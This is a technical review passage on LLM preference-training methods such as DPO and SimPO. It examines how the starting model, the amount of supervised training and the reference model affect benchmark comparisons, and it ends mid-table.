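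An instruct model would also have been a poor match for UltraFeedback's responses, which other models wrote. To reduce this mismatch, the team kept the prompts but had the instruct model write five new responses to each. PairRM, an open reward model, scored them, and the highest and lowest scorers became the preferred and rejected responses. The team did this once, before training, so the pairs match the starting model but were not updated as it changed.

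The two setups therefore differ in more than the starting model:

| | Base setup | Instruct setup |
|---|---|---|
| Training before the experiment | One pass over a public dataset | Mostly undisclosed |
| Writer of the preference pairs | Several outside models | The starting model |
| Scorer of the pairs | GPT-4 | PairRM |

### Gains in the two setups

The table below shows the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 that Meng and colleagues report. The last two columns show gains calculated from their figures.

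| Starting model | Before | DPO | SimPO | SimPO's gain in points | SimPO's gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, Base setup | 6.2% | 18.2% | 22.0% | 15.8 | 1.45 |
| Llama-3-8B, Instruct setup | 26.0% | 40.3% | 44.7% | 18.7 | 0.83 |
| Mistral-7B, Base setup | 8.4% | 15.1% | 21.5% | 13.1 | 1.09 |
| Mistral-7B, Instruct setup | 17.1% | 26.8% | 32.1% | 15.0 | 0.83 |

With Llama-3, SimPO gains 18.7 points in the Instruct setup and 15.8 in the Base setup. The order reverses in log-odds, which account for the different starting levels. The gain is then 0.83 in the Instruct setup and 1.45 in the Base setup, multiplying the odds of a win by about 2.3 and 4.3, respectively. The same reversal occurs for SimPO with Mistral and for DPO with both model families. A claim that preference training works better from an instruct model would therefore depend on the choice of scale.

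SimPO beats DPO in all four settings, by 3.8 to 6.4 points. Each method had its own search over learning rates and other hyperparameters, and all methods within a setting used the same starting model and preference pairs. The ranking of these two methods on this benchmark is therefore much better supported than any comparison across the rows.

Other rankings changed with the setup. CPO, like SimPO, needs no reference model, but it uses total log-probabilities and adds a supervised loss on the preferred response. On Arena-Hard, a test of 500 difficult and mostly technical questions, CPO scored 6.9% from the Mistral Base model, while DPO scored 10.4%. From Mistral-Instruct, CPO scored highest of all the methods at 22.6%, compared with 21.0% for SimPO and 16.3% for DPO. The 95% intervals of CPO and DPO do not overlap in either setup, so sampling of the test questions does not explain the reversal.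 CPO's lead over SimPO is small enough that it could be noise.

Meng and colleagues suspect that answer length influenced CPO's Arena-Hard score, because CPO's answers were about 50% longer than SimPO's and Arena-Hard did not correct for length. Results on AlpacaEval 2 support this. Starting from Mistral-Instruct, CPO beats DPO on raw win rate (28.8% to 24.9%) but trails after the length correction (23.8% to 26.8%). The Arena-Hard scores do reverse, but the reversal may reflect how each setup affects the length of CPO's answers more than how well CPO learns preferences.

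### What the setups leave mixed together

Meng and colleagues suggest that scores are higher in the Instruct setup probably because the starting models are better and because those models write better preference data. Their design cannot separate these causes without at least one crossed run, such as training the instruct model on the original UltraFeedback pairs or the UltraChat-trained model on pairs it had written itself.

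A July 2024 update to the SimPO experiments kept Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the starting model but used a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, to rank the generated responses. DPO's length-controlled win rate rose from 40.3% to 48.2%, and SimPO's from 44.7% to 53.7%, though SimPO also received new values of β and γ. DPO's 7.9-point increase is almost twice the original 4.4-point gap between the two methods. With the stronger scorer, SimPO's gain over the untouched instruct model is 1.19 in log-odds, much closer to the 1.45 of the Base setup. Much of the apparent log-odds difference between the starting models could therefore be due to PairRM, the original scorer.

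The update also narrowed some differences between methods. On Arena-Hard, IPO, SimPO, DPO and a length-regularised version of DPO all scored between 35% and 37%. Meng and colleagues conclude that the choice of algorithm matters less with a strong starting model and good data. If they are right, two methods that perform equally well in the Instruct setup may still differ when training starts from a weaker model.

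A study that starts from a strong instruct model and reports only chat scores can also miss losses in other skills. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 68.7% before the experiment, 49.8% after DPO and 50.7% after SimPO. In the Base setup, the score fell from 46.3% to 38.7% after DPO and 31.5% after SimPO. The instruct model started with a higher score and lost more of it under DPO, which fits the idea that a second round of training can undo parts of the first. The team offers other possible explanations, including the choice of training data and settings, and a mismatch in the prompt format used for testing. With the ArmoRM pairs, DPO still lowered the instruct model's score to 54.5%.

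### How later papers took up the setups

Meng and colleagues released their models and code, and encouraged others to adopt their settings for "better and fairer comparisons". Many researchers adopted the settings, for somewhat different reasons.

Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *ConfPO*, tested a version of SimPO that trains only on the tokens to which the model gives a below-average probability. They reused both setups, including the released supervised models and the regenerated pairs, retrained SimPO with its published settings, and used the released checkpoints for the other methods. This reuse means that a new method needs few new training runs, and it makes any difference from SimPO easier to attribute to token selection. Their gains over SimPO on the length-controlled win rate range from 0.3 points with Llama-3-Instruct to 2.1 with Mistral-Instruct.

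They also chose a different version of the AlpacaEval judge because it agrees better with human annotators. This tests how much the earlier numbers depend on the judge. With the new judge, DPO gains 18.5 points in the Llama-3 Base setup and 10.7 in the Llama-3-Instruct setup, compared with 12.0 and 14.3 under the old one. Which setup shows the larger gain in points therefore depends on the judge, although the DPO checkpoints are the released ones. In log-odds, the gain is larger in the Base setup under both judges.

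*AMPO* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2025) used only the Instruct setup, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It repeats almost word for word the earlier reasoning that such models are more capable and robust, though less transparent because their makers have not disclosed the preference training. The method selects one good response and several varied bad ones from a large set for each prompt, so the instruct model generated 32 responses per prompt instead of five, and another reward model scored them. The best variant reached 52.4%, against 47.6% for SimPO trained on the best and worst responses.

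This design can support the claim that the paper's method of selecting responses beats simply choosing the best and worst, since both methods start from the same model and draw on the same pool of responses. It cannot show how much preference training adds to supervised training, because it includes no supervised model of known origin. Although the paper nominally follows the Instruct setup, its scores are not comparable with the earlier ones, since both the number of responses and the scorer have changed.

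*Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* keeps both setups, along with the published pairs and training settings, and adds Google's Gemma-2-9B-it to the instruct models. The Instruct setup is described as attractive because its pairs are close to on-policy data. In the paper, DPO from Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the ArmoRM pairs reaches 65.9% on AlpacaEval, while Meng and colleagues reported 48.2%. The two DPO models scored almost the same on Arena-Hard, 36.3% and 35.2%, and wrote answers of almost the same average length. This suggests a difference in the AlpacaEval scoring, but the two reported scores for the instruct model before DPO differ by only 2.4 points, so the cause remains unclear. The discrepancy doesn't affect the paper's comparison of DPO with and without its change to the training data, as long as the same procedure scored both models.

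In *Triple Preference Optimization*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) changed the supervised stage instead. They followed the two setups with what they call minor adjustments. Their method trains on three ranked responses to each prompt in a single step. For the Base setting, they took the best, a middle and a worse response from UltraFeedback, with a minimum score gap between them. The rival methods used the same text in two stages, first fine-tuning a pretrained model on the best responses and then training on the other two as a preference pair. This is close to Preferred-FT, except that the response used for supervised training does not reappear in the pair.

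A small supervised stage can reverse the apparent effect of DPO. With 10,000 examples, the Llama model of Saeidi and colleagues scored 27.7% on GSM8K after supervised training and 36.7% after DPO. In SimPO's Base setup, DPO lowered the score from 46.3% to 38.7%. The final scores are only two points apart, so whether DPO appears to help or hurt depends on the supervised baseline, which each team trained itself. The datasets also differ, so the supervised stage may not be the only cause of the opposite results.

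In its Instruct setting, one published experiment replaced supervised models with instruction-tuned ones, with the stated aim of examining the effect of that change. It took the rival methods' best checkpoints from the SimPO project. The training data was no longer equal, because the new method trained on three responses to each prompt and the rival checkpoints had trained on two. Better results could therefore come from the third response as well as from the new loss.

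In April 2026, Liao, Zheng and colleagues still used the same two setups and two model families in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*. Their method adjusts SimPO's margin γ separately for each pair, so that researchers don't have to search for a good value. They cite an intermediate paper for the design, which suggests that the setups had become a convention passed from paper to paper. Their best length-controlled score from Llama-3-8B-Instruct was 49.1%, against 48.5% for the strongest earlier method in the table. This 0.6-point lead is less than half the standard error that the SimPO paper reports for win rates at this level.

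### Same starting model, different numbers

The five papers that list Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2 before any further training give it three different names and three different scores:

| Paper | Name in the results table | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | SFT | 26.0% |
| Gupta and colleagues | Base | 28.4% |
| Yoon and colleagues | SFT | 33.1% |
| *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* | SFT | 28.4% |
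| Liao and colleagues | Initial | 26.0% |

"Base" is the most misleading of these names, because elsewhere it means a model without instruction training. The 7.1-point spread comes from the evaluation alone, since all five papers name the same released model, and it is larger than most of the advantages the papers claim for their methods. Comparing one paper's starting score with another's trained score can therefore make a gain appear or disappear without any training.

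The first and last rows agree for a different reason. Liao and colleagues write that they tuned each baseline extensively, but the AlpacaEval scores in their table for the starting models, DPO, CPO and SimPO match those published in 2024 to the decimal in all four settings. New training runs and sampling would be unlikely to reproduce so many figures exactly, so the table most likely reuses the published ones. Copying scores saves work and does no harm when the evaluation is identical. But then no single team has run the same test on the new method and its competitors, so a small lead is weaker evidence that the new method is better.

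Copied figures can also repeat old mistakes. The main results table of Meng and colleagues gives length-controlled scores from the Llama-3 Base model for three older methods: 12.1% for RRHF, 12.3% for SLiC-HF and 10.8% for CPO. A detailed table in their appendix has the same three numbers in a different order, 10.8%, 12.1% and 12.3%, so at least one table has the wrong labels. When Yoon and colleagues re-evaluated the released checkpoints, RRHF came last of the three and CPO first, which agrees with the appendix. The 2026 table of Liao and colleagues has the main table's version, with CPO behind SLiC-HF. If the main table is wrong, the error does not affect DPO or SimPO, but it remained for two years in figures that later readers would take for a new measurement.

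### Is the convention worth keeping?

Shared setups solve a problem that the DPO paper faced with its dialogue data. When every team has the same starting weights and preference pairs, researchers can train a rival method themselves or evaluate a checkpoint from the same start, so they don't have to judge the method by a public model of unknown quality. The two setups also test each method from four starting models, and a method that wins from all four has better support than one that wins from a single start. SimPO, for example, consistently beats DPO on AlpacaEval 2.

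Starting from an existing instruct model also saves data and work, though the papers seldom give this as a reason for their choice. Liao and colleagues report training times of roughly 6 to 10 hours per method on four data-centre GPUs, which a university group can manage for several methods. Producing an instruct model of comparable strength from a base model would take far more data and work, and the result would still differ from the models people use.

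Starting from an instruct model is also closer to practice, since a company or researcher who wants a better assistant will usually begin with the best one available rather than a base model trained for one epoch on UltraChat. Meng and colleagues applied SimPO to Gemma-2-9B-it and raised it from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena, the highest position at the time for a model with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The instruct model is the right baseline, not a substitute, for testing whether a finished assistant can still improve.

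Results from an instruct model are harder to interpret when the experiment has to answer a question about preference training in general. Nobody outside the developer knows which preferences the model has already learned, or whether its earlier training used prompts like those in UltraFeedback. One method may look better because it complements that hidden training. The Base setup guards against this because it includes the only supervised model whose training history readers can check, so a paper that omits this setup to save time loses that safeguard.

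The models also become outdated. Mistral-7B dates from 2023 and Llama-3-8B from 2024, and by the time of the 2026 paper, researchers had been comparing methods on them for two years. Researchers who keep adjusting new losses to the same models and the same 805 instructions will eventually find settings that work only there. The opponent model in AlpacaEval 2 is also becoming outdated. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that Gemma-2-9B-it reaches 78.4% with plain DPO and 79.7% with the proposed change, which leaves little room to tell good methods apart.

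The Base setup is easier to update because researchers can apply its recipe to any newly released base model. The Instruct setup is tied to particular checkpoints. Switching to newer ones means accepting another undisclosed training history and rerunning every rival method, which gives up much of the saved work that made the convention attractive.

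## Experiments that change the starting model

The Base and Instruct setups differ in several ways at once, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the starting model. A smaller group of experiments varies the starting model more deliberately. Some run the same methods from a base model, an SFT model and an instruct model, while others change the amount of supervised training or the size of the model.

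### One supervised stage for every method

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared eight preference methods under a common procedure. Two of them, ORPO and ASFT, normally start from a base model and do supervised and preference training in a single stage. For a pair in which the model gives the preferred response probability *p* and the rejected one probability *q*, the ORPO loss is

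$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}}=-\log p-\lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\log\frac{q}{1-q}\right)$$

Both probabilities are averaged per token to keep response length from dominating the comparison. There is no reference model. The first term is ordinary supervised training on the preferred response. The second compares the odds of the two responses, and λ sets its weight. ASFT has the same structure but raises the odds of the preferred response and lowers the odds of the other separately.

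The team trained Llama 3.1 8B with both methods in their original form, and then again after a separate supervised stage. That stage used the preferred responses of UltraFeedback, so the resulting SFT model, with a length-controlled win rate of 6.7% on AlpacaEval 2, is a Preferred-FT model. DPO reached 23.4% from it. The other two methods scored as follows:

| Starting model and loss | ORPO | ASFT |
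|---|---|---|
| Base model, full loss | 14.8% | 14.5% |
| SFT model, full loss | 13.4% | 11.4% |
| SFT model, preference term alone | 24.1% | 16.4% |

ORPO looks much weaker than DPO in its original form but is level with it in the last row. The better starting model may not explain the whole 9.3-point rise, because the loss changed as well. The middle row helps to separate the two effects. With the full loss, starting from the SFT model instead of the base model lowers ORPO's score by 1.4 points, which sampling error could explain, and ASFT's by 3.1. Dropping the supervised term then adds 10.7 points for ORPO and 5.0 for ASFT.

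The algebra suggests why the supervised term might do harm. Written out, the preference part of the ORPO loss is λ times

$$-\log p-\log(1-q)+\log\big[p(1-q)+q(1-p)\big]$$

so it already contains the supervised term −log *p*. Its overall pull fades once the model clearly separates the two responses. The extra supervised term takes no account of the rejected response, and it keeps the model imitating text that the SFT model has already seen.

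The experiment does not train the base model with the preference term alone, so it cannot show whether the supervised stage is necessary or whether this shorter loss would have done as well without it. The learning rates also differ. From the base model, ORPO did best at 10⁻⁵. From the SFT model, the highest rate tried was 10⁻⁶, and the full loss did best at that rate, so a higher one might have narrowed the gap. The table shows that ORPO can perform better than it does in its published form, but not how much of the improvement comes from changing the starting model.

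### A tenth of the supervised data is nearly enough

In a second experiment, Gorbatovski and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model on seven portions of UltraChat, from 1% (2,079 conversations) to all 207,865, then applied all eight methods to each of these models and to the untouched base model. Every method levelled off at around 10% of the data, with at least 95% of its full-data score, and much of the benefit was already present at 5%. They cite earlier work on distribution shift by Xu and colleagues, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), as part of the motivation for the experiment.

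This weakens one common reason for using a substitute. When the base model is public, about 20,000 conversations are enough to train a usable supervised starting model with 8 billion parameters. The team's training runs took three to six hours each on eight data-centre GPUs. If a full supervised pass falls in that range, a tenth of a pass would take 20 to 40 minutes. Most groups with enough compute for the preference training could also run this.

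The 95% figure, however, measures models only after preference training, so it doesn't show how well the SFT model itself scores. An SFT model trained on a tenth of the data could be a good starting point for DPO but a poor baseline. If its win rate is well below that of a fully trained SFT model, but DPO reaches almost the same win rate from either, using it as the baseline will make DPO's gain look larger. A paper that starts DPO from an SFT model trained on less data should therefore also fully train an SFT model as the baseline, and report the scores of both.

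Very small supervised sets also change the ranking. With less than 5% of the supervised data, DPO and IPO kept their lead over the other methods. Both use a reference model, but IPO aims for a fixed gap between the two responses instead of an ever wider one. At 3%, ASFT overtook ORPO and SimPO, which both beat it comfortably with more data. But every method ran with settings chosen for the full supervised set, so some may have fallen behind only because those settings didn't suit the smaller sets.

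The choice of supervised data mattered more for the baseline than for the final model. Training on UltraChat instead of UltraFeedback's preferred responses raised the SFT model's length-controlled win rate from 6.7% to 10.3%. On Arena-Hard, DPO scored 17.5% after UltraFeedback and 19.0% after UltraChat, each with a margin of error of nearly two points. The UltraChat score came from a search over six values of β.

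### Four sizes of instruct model

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) varied the size of the starting model, training Qwen 2.5 Instruct models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on GSM8K problems. Its results tables label the models before this training "Base Model", although they had already been trained as assistants. The study compared SFT with preference methods instead of using it to prepare models for them. SFT trained the instruct models on the dataset's reference solutions, while DPO and the other preference methods used pairs that the models had generated themselves.

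These are the main accuracy scores, which count an answer only if it appears in the expected format. KTO learns from single responses marked good or bad rather than from pairs of responses.

| | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct model before training | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 52.2% | not run | 81.4% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% |
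| SimPO | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |

Among these five methods, SimPO is last at 1.5 billion parameters and first at 7 billion, while SFT goes from first to last. Li attributes the reversal to scale, but each size is also a different instruct model with its own tendencies. The 3-billion-parameter model scores only a third as high as the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which shows how much those tendencies can affect the results.

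The reason is format. Under flexible matching, which accepts a correct number without the prescribed layout, the untrained 3B model scores 62.9%. Li reports both scores for several models:

| Model | Strict matching | Flexible matching |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, before training | 10.7% | 62.9% |
| 3B, SFT | 18.0% | 44.3% |
| 3B, DPO | 16.5% | 42.9% |
| 3B, SimPO | 6.9% | 40.6% |
| 7B, SFT | 76.4% | 80.3% |
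| 7B, DPO | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| 7B, IPO | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| 7B, KTO | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| 7B, SimPO | 85.8% | 81.0% |

At 3B, SFT gains more than 7 points under strict matching but loses more than 18 under flexible matching, so whether training appears to help or hurt depends on the scoring rule. At 7B, SimPO ranks first under strict matching but fourth of five under flexible matching. Its strict score is higher than its flexible score, so the flexible rule must sometimes extract the wrong number from a correct answer. The untrained 1.5B and 7B models have no flexible scores, so it is unclear how much of the gains at those sizes comes from format.

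Mistaking a layout mismatch for weakness is a particular danger when the baseline is an instruct model. Researchers expect a base model to ignore the required layout and the first stage of training to fix that. But an instruct model already has its own layout, and if that clashes with the benchmark's, the baseline looks weak for a reason that has little to do with its ability.

SimPO's bad results at the smaller sizes may also be partly due to its settings. Li set β to 0.1 and the margin γ to 0.5, so the preferred response's average log-probability per token has to exceed the rejected response's by γ/β, or 5, which makes its tokens about 150 times as likely on average. Gorbatovski and colleagues followed the advice of SimPO's designers and kept γ/β at 0.5, which requires a factor of only 1.6. SimPO came first at 7B with the same settings Li used at the smaller sizes, so the settings can't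 explain the whole reversal, but they make the small-model result weak evidence against SimPO.

The number of independent runs is also small. Li found that the training software had ignored the random seed, so supposedly separate runs were almost always copies of one another. After fixing this, Li retrained the five methods three times each at 1.5B. SimPO averaged 38.7%, compared with 43.4% in the original run. At 3B, only DPO has two independent runs, which scored 16.5% and 12.4%. Li did not repeat the 7B runs, so SimPO's two-point lead over DPO at that size is based on a single run of each.

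The 7B models were also trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. At 3B, LoRA and full training gave similar results, and Li takes this as a sign that LoRA did not cause the reversal. This inference is reasonable but not strong, since format problems dominated every score at 3B. All the training data is mathematics, and the methods hardly differ outside it. At 1.5B, the untrained and trained models all average between 59.0% and 59.5% on three general benchmarks.

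Li also tested 20 variants of DPO, each with five runs starting from the 1.5B instruct model. The best, ORPO, scored 4.1 points higher than ordinary DPO, but no variant's advantage was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Five runs are too few to rule out an advantage of that size, so the result is better taken as a reason to be wary of small published gains than as proof that all the variants are equal.

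### With, without and in place of supervised training

Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Alignment*, ran four methods on UltraFeedback from three relatives of Mistral-7B. The first start was an SFT model trained on UltraChat, the second was the base model, and the third was Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. Unlike the Instruct setup in the SimPO experiments, this design keeps the same preference pairs for every start. The GSM8K scores were:

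| Method | From the SFT model | From the base model | From the instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 30.6% | 36.0% | 33.6% |
| IPO | 31.3% | 19.9% | 38.1% |
| CPO | 27.9% | 34.2% | 38.5% |
| KTO | 34.7% | 42.2% | 38.3% |

CPO scored lowest when training started from the SFT model and nominally highest when it started from the instruct model, although the top three scores from the instruct model were within half a point of one another. Skipping SFT lowered IPO's score by more than 11 points and raised the scores of the other three methods. The pattern was different on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers in conversation. Without SFT, DPO and IPO did worse than the SFT model, while KTO and CPO roughly matched it. Starting from the instruct model changed the order again, with IPO scoring 7.60 out of 10, DPO and KTO 7.51, and CPO 7.08.

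The table does not establish that supervised training hurts mathematics under DPO, because only one of the three starting models has a reported score from before preference training. That is the SFT model, which scores 26.8% on GSM8K. If the original base model was already better than that, UltraChat training may have reduced its mathematical ability, and DPO from the base model may have only preserved it.

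The same gap affects the paper's main claim about instruct models, that preference training from them greatly improves truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the four methods scored between 63.9% and 68.2% when starting from the instruct model. The baseline, which scored 49.5%, was the instruct model after further supervised training. The difference may therefore arise because preference training raised the instruct model's score or because the extra supervised training lowered it. A single evaluation of the instruct model without further training would have settled this.

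Saeidi and colleagues also used one learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁷, and one β for all methods and starting models. Gorbatovski and colleagues searched learning rates between 6 × 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ when starting from a base model, at least twelve times higher, though with much larger batches. A setting that suits an SFT model may be wrong for a base model, so comparing starting models under the same settings may be unfair. The settings need a separate search for each starting model, just as they do for each method.

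### When supervised training beats DPO

The clearest reversal comes from *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024), a study by researchers at Mila, a research institute in Montreal, and IBM. It paired two base models with instruct models built on them: LLaMA-1 with Vicuna, and Mistral-7B with Mistral-7B-Instruct. The team trained each on BeaverTails, a dataset of preference pairs about helpfulness and safety, using either SFT on the preferred responses or DPO on the pairs. These are the win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval after training on the helpfulness pairs with LoRA:

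| Starting model | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 (base) | 4.9% | 3.0% |
| Vicuna (instruct) | 12.4% | 20.4% |
| Mistral-7B (base) | 8.9% | 6.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 12.3% | 19.0% |

SFT beats DPO when training starts from a base model, but DPO wins by a wide margin when it starts from an instruct model. The pattern also holds for the safety pairs and for QLoRA, a version of LoRA that uses less memory, so on BeaverTails SFT wins all eight comparisons from base models and DPO wins all eight from instruct models. On Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, DPO still wins every comparison from the instruct models, but on the helpfulness pairs it also beats SFT from both base models, with 2.2% versus 0.4% for LLaMA-1 and 3.1% versus 2.4% for Mistral.

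The likely reason is that a base model has not yet learned to answer instructions, and SFT teaches that directly. DPO only teaches it to make one response more likely relative to another, which it can do without becoming good at writing either. In one case, DPO on the helpfulness pairs with QLoRA lowered the base Mistral model's score on a toxicity test, where higher is better, from 1.3 to −9.4. The same training raised Mistral-7B-Instruct's score from 1.3 to 2.2. An instruct model can already answer instructions, and supervised training on BeaverTails can pull it towards responses that are worse than its own. The instruct model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 53.5% to 51.9% after SFT and stayed at 53.5% after DPO.

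SFT adapted fewer parts of the network than DPO did, with larger added matrices and a higher learning rate. These differences could favor one method overall, but each method kept the same settings across all four starting models, so they do not easily explain why the better method changes from one starting model to another. The team ran every experiment with five seeds.

This result matters for the choice of substitute. A researcher who has no matched supervised model and starts from an instruct model will probably find that DPO beats further SFT. The finding would hold for that model, but it would not show that preference training is better than supervised training, because the model's developer had already obtained most of the gains from supervised training.

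Starting from a model labeled "instruct" does not guarantee this outcome, as Li's results show. SFT added 0.6 points to the 7B instruct model and DPO added 8.0. For the 1.5B instruct model, SFT added 23.2 points and DPO added 17.9. The outcome depends on how much the starting model still has to learn from the supervised examples, which a developer's label does not reliably indicate.

### More passes over the same supervised data

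Which preference method performs best can also depend on how long the supervised stage lasts. Li, Yu and Wang (2026), in *From SFT to RL*, trained Qwen3-4B to find security flaws in C and C++ code. Each test item pairs a flawed piece of code with its repaired version, and the model gets credit only if it identifies the flaw in the first and recognises that the second no longer has it. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, generated the supervised examples, and a judge model filtered out incorrect analyses.

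Preference training usually starts after one or two supervised passes. In this paper, using five passes instead of one raised DPO's score by 34.9% and ORPO's by 14.5% in relative terms. DPO was ahead after five passes but ORPO was ahead after one, so stopping there would have made ORPO look better. In the final comparison, DPO scores 16.9% and ORPO 15.1%. If those are the five-pass models, the one-pass scores were about 12.6% and 13.2%.

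These percentages describe the final models, and part of the rise comes from SFT. The SFT model scores 15.0% in the final table, so DPO adds about 2.0 points and ORPO 0.2. The 34.9% figure greatly overstates the extra benefit of preference training.

Li and colleagues also trained the two methods on different pairs, sampling DPO's from the SFT model and ORPO's from the larger teacher model. A better SFT model therefore gave DPO a better start, a better reference and probably better pairs, while ORPO gained only the better start. Their conclusion that DPO depends more than ORPO on a good SFT model may be right, but the difference in data could produce the same pattern. Running ORPO on the SFT model's pairs would test whether it did.

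The same project found the opposite effect in reinforcement learning. It used GRPO, in which the model writes a group of answers to each problem and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. GRPO did much worse without a supervised stage, but its result was 9.1% lower, in relative terms, after five supervised passes than after three. So DPO and GRPO had different best checkpoints, even with the same model, task and supervised data.

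### Does the better start finish higher?

In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether a higher-scoring starting model always leads to a better final model in mathematics. If it did, researchers could simply choose the highest-scoring model available as a substitute. The team trained hundreds of models, varying the supervised data, the number of passes over it and the learning rate, then trained many of them further with GRPO. The work took more than a million GPU hours, and each score is an average over 64 attempts at seven benchmarks.

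The assumption that a better starting model will also be better after reinforcement learning holds loosely, so choosing the better start is reasonable but fails often enough to matter. Across sets of supervised models built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct, the rank correlation between scores before and after reinforcement learning was between 0.69 and 0.78, where 1 would mean identical rankings. In one set of Llama models, a linear fit on the earlier score explained only 43% of the variation in the later one.

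In these failures, supervised training raised the model's score without a matching gain after reinforcement learning. Repeating the same supervised examples kept raising the Mistral model's supervised score for up to four passes, but its score after reinforcement learning stopped improving after two. Training on the shortest solutions raised the supervised score quickly and left less room for later gains. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the only base model in the study, most supervised training raised the score before reinforcement learning but made the final score lower than running reinforcement learning directly on the base model. A few supervised sets that included the longest solutions were exceptions.

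The share of problems that a model solves at least once in 64 attempts predicted the final score better, with a rank correlation between 0.92 and 0.98. This agrees with the theory of coverage. GRPO can only reinforce correct answers that the model writes, so a model that sometimes solves a hard problem has more to gain than one that always solves the easy ones.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to DPO. Kang and colleagues used rewards that a program can check, without human preferences or a KL penalty, and they name DPO as a subject for later work. In DPO with fixed pairs, the data supplies the good answer, so the model does not need to write it. In the vulnerability study, longer supervised training helped DPO but eventually hurt GRPO, which suggests that the two respond differently. On-policy forms of DPO probably fall between them, because their pairs come from the model's own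 answers.

The result supports the InstructGPT team's decision to start from one supervised model and use another, trained for longer, as the baseline. If the strongest supervised model is not always the best starting point, a single model may not work well as both starting point and baseline, and it is fairest to report the scores of both the actual starting model and the best supervised model.

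### Rankings that survive a new start

The best-supported ranking across starting models places pairwise methods above pointwise ones. Gorbatovski and colleagues compare four pairwise methods (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO), which use only the difference between the two responses' scores, with four they call pointwise, which push each response's score up or down separately. After a common supervised stage on Llama 3.1 8B, and with settings tuned separately for each method, the pairwise methods scored between 19.0% and 21.5% on Arena-Hard and the pointwise ones between 13.5% and 17.3%. By chance alone, all four pairwise methods would outscore all four pointwise ones about once in 70 tries, because there are 70 ways to split eight methods into a top four and a bottom four.

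The same separation appeared with Mistral-7B, but with the smaller Llama 3.2 3B the two groups were too close to separate reliably. The team thinks the difference shows only when a task is neither very easy nor very hard for the model. All of these chat experiments start from a base model and a known supervised stage, so they do not show that the ranking holds when training starts from an instruct model. Li's 1.5B results, which do start from an instruct model, show no sign of the ranking. CalDPO, a pointwise method, averaged 52.2% and DPO 49.8%, a difference that could be noise.

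The evidence also supports the conclusion that DPO needs some supervised training first if the goal is a model that converses well. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that even a small supervised stage brought large gains over the raw base model. Saeidi and colleagues found that DPO without one did worse than SFT on MT-Bench, and the LLaMA-1 and Mistral comparisons on BeaverTails also support the conclusion. The three studies use different models, datasets and training methods. The conclusion does not extend to every benchmark or method, since KTO and CPO did about as well as SFT on MT-Bench without a supervised stage.

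SimPO's advantage over DPO is less consistent. In its designers' experiments, SimPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 from all four starting models. In the common procedure on Llama 3.1 8B, SimPO scored 21.5% on Arena-Hard and DPO scored 19.0%, with overlapping margins of error. In Li's mathematics experiments, SimPO lost by 10 points at 1.5B, and at 7B it won or lost depending on how the answers were parsed. The claim that SimPO outperforms DPO is sound for chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with well-chosen settings, but there is little reason to extend it further.

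The ranking of SFT and DPO is the least stable. It reversed between base and instruct models in the BeaverTails experiments, and between two sizes of instruct model in Li's. Papers often set out to measure this ranking, unlike a small difference between two versions of DPO. Using an instruct model as a substitute tends to bias the comparison towards DPO from the start.

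## Experiments that change the reference model

In most of the experiments so far, changing the starting model also changed the reference model, because the reference was a frozen copy of the starting model. DPO does not require the two to match. The reference only has to assign a probability to each response in the training pairs, so researchers can use any model whose probabilities they can read. A group that has trained its own modest SFT model can start from that model and use a released instruct model as the reference.

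### What a separate reference does

The reference affects training through each pair's weight, σ(β(Δ_ref − Δ_θ)), where Δ_ref and Δ_θ are the margins by which the reference and the model in training favour the preferred response. If the reference is a copy of the initial model, the two margins are equal at first and every pair has a weight of 0.5. With a different reference, the weights are uneven from the first step. Pairs on which the reference has a larger margin than the model in training get more than 0.5, and the others get less.

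The reference's margins also act as targets. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that as β grows, the DPO loss divided by β approaches max(0, Δ_ref − Δ_θ), where Δ_ref and Δ_θ are the margins of the reference and the model being trained. With a large β, training therefore raises the model's margin on each pair until it reaches the reference's, then stops. If the reference is a copy of the starting model, the margins are equal from the start and the model has nothing to learn.

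### How much β matters

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the ordinary case, in which the reference is a copy of the start. They ran DPO on UltraFeedback from two public SFT models, one built on Mistral-7B and the other, Tulu-2-7B, on Llama 2. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent:

| β | Mistral-7B SFT | Tulu-2-7B |
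|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 |
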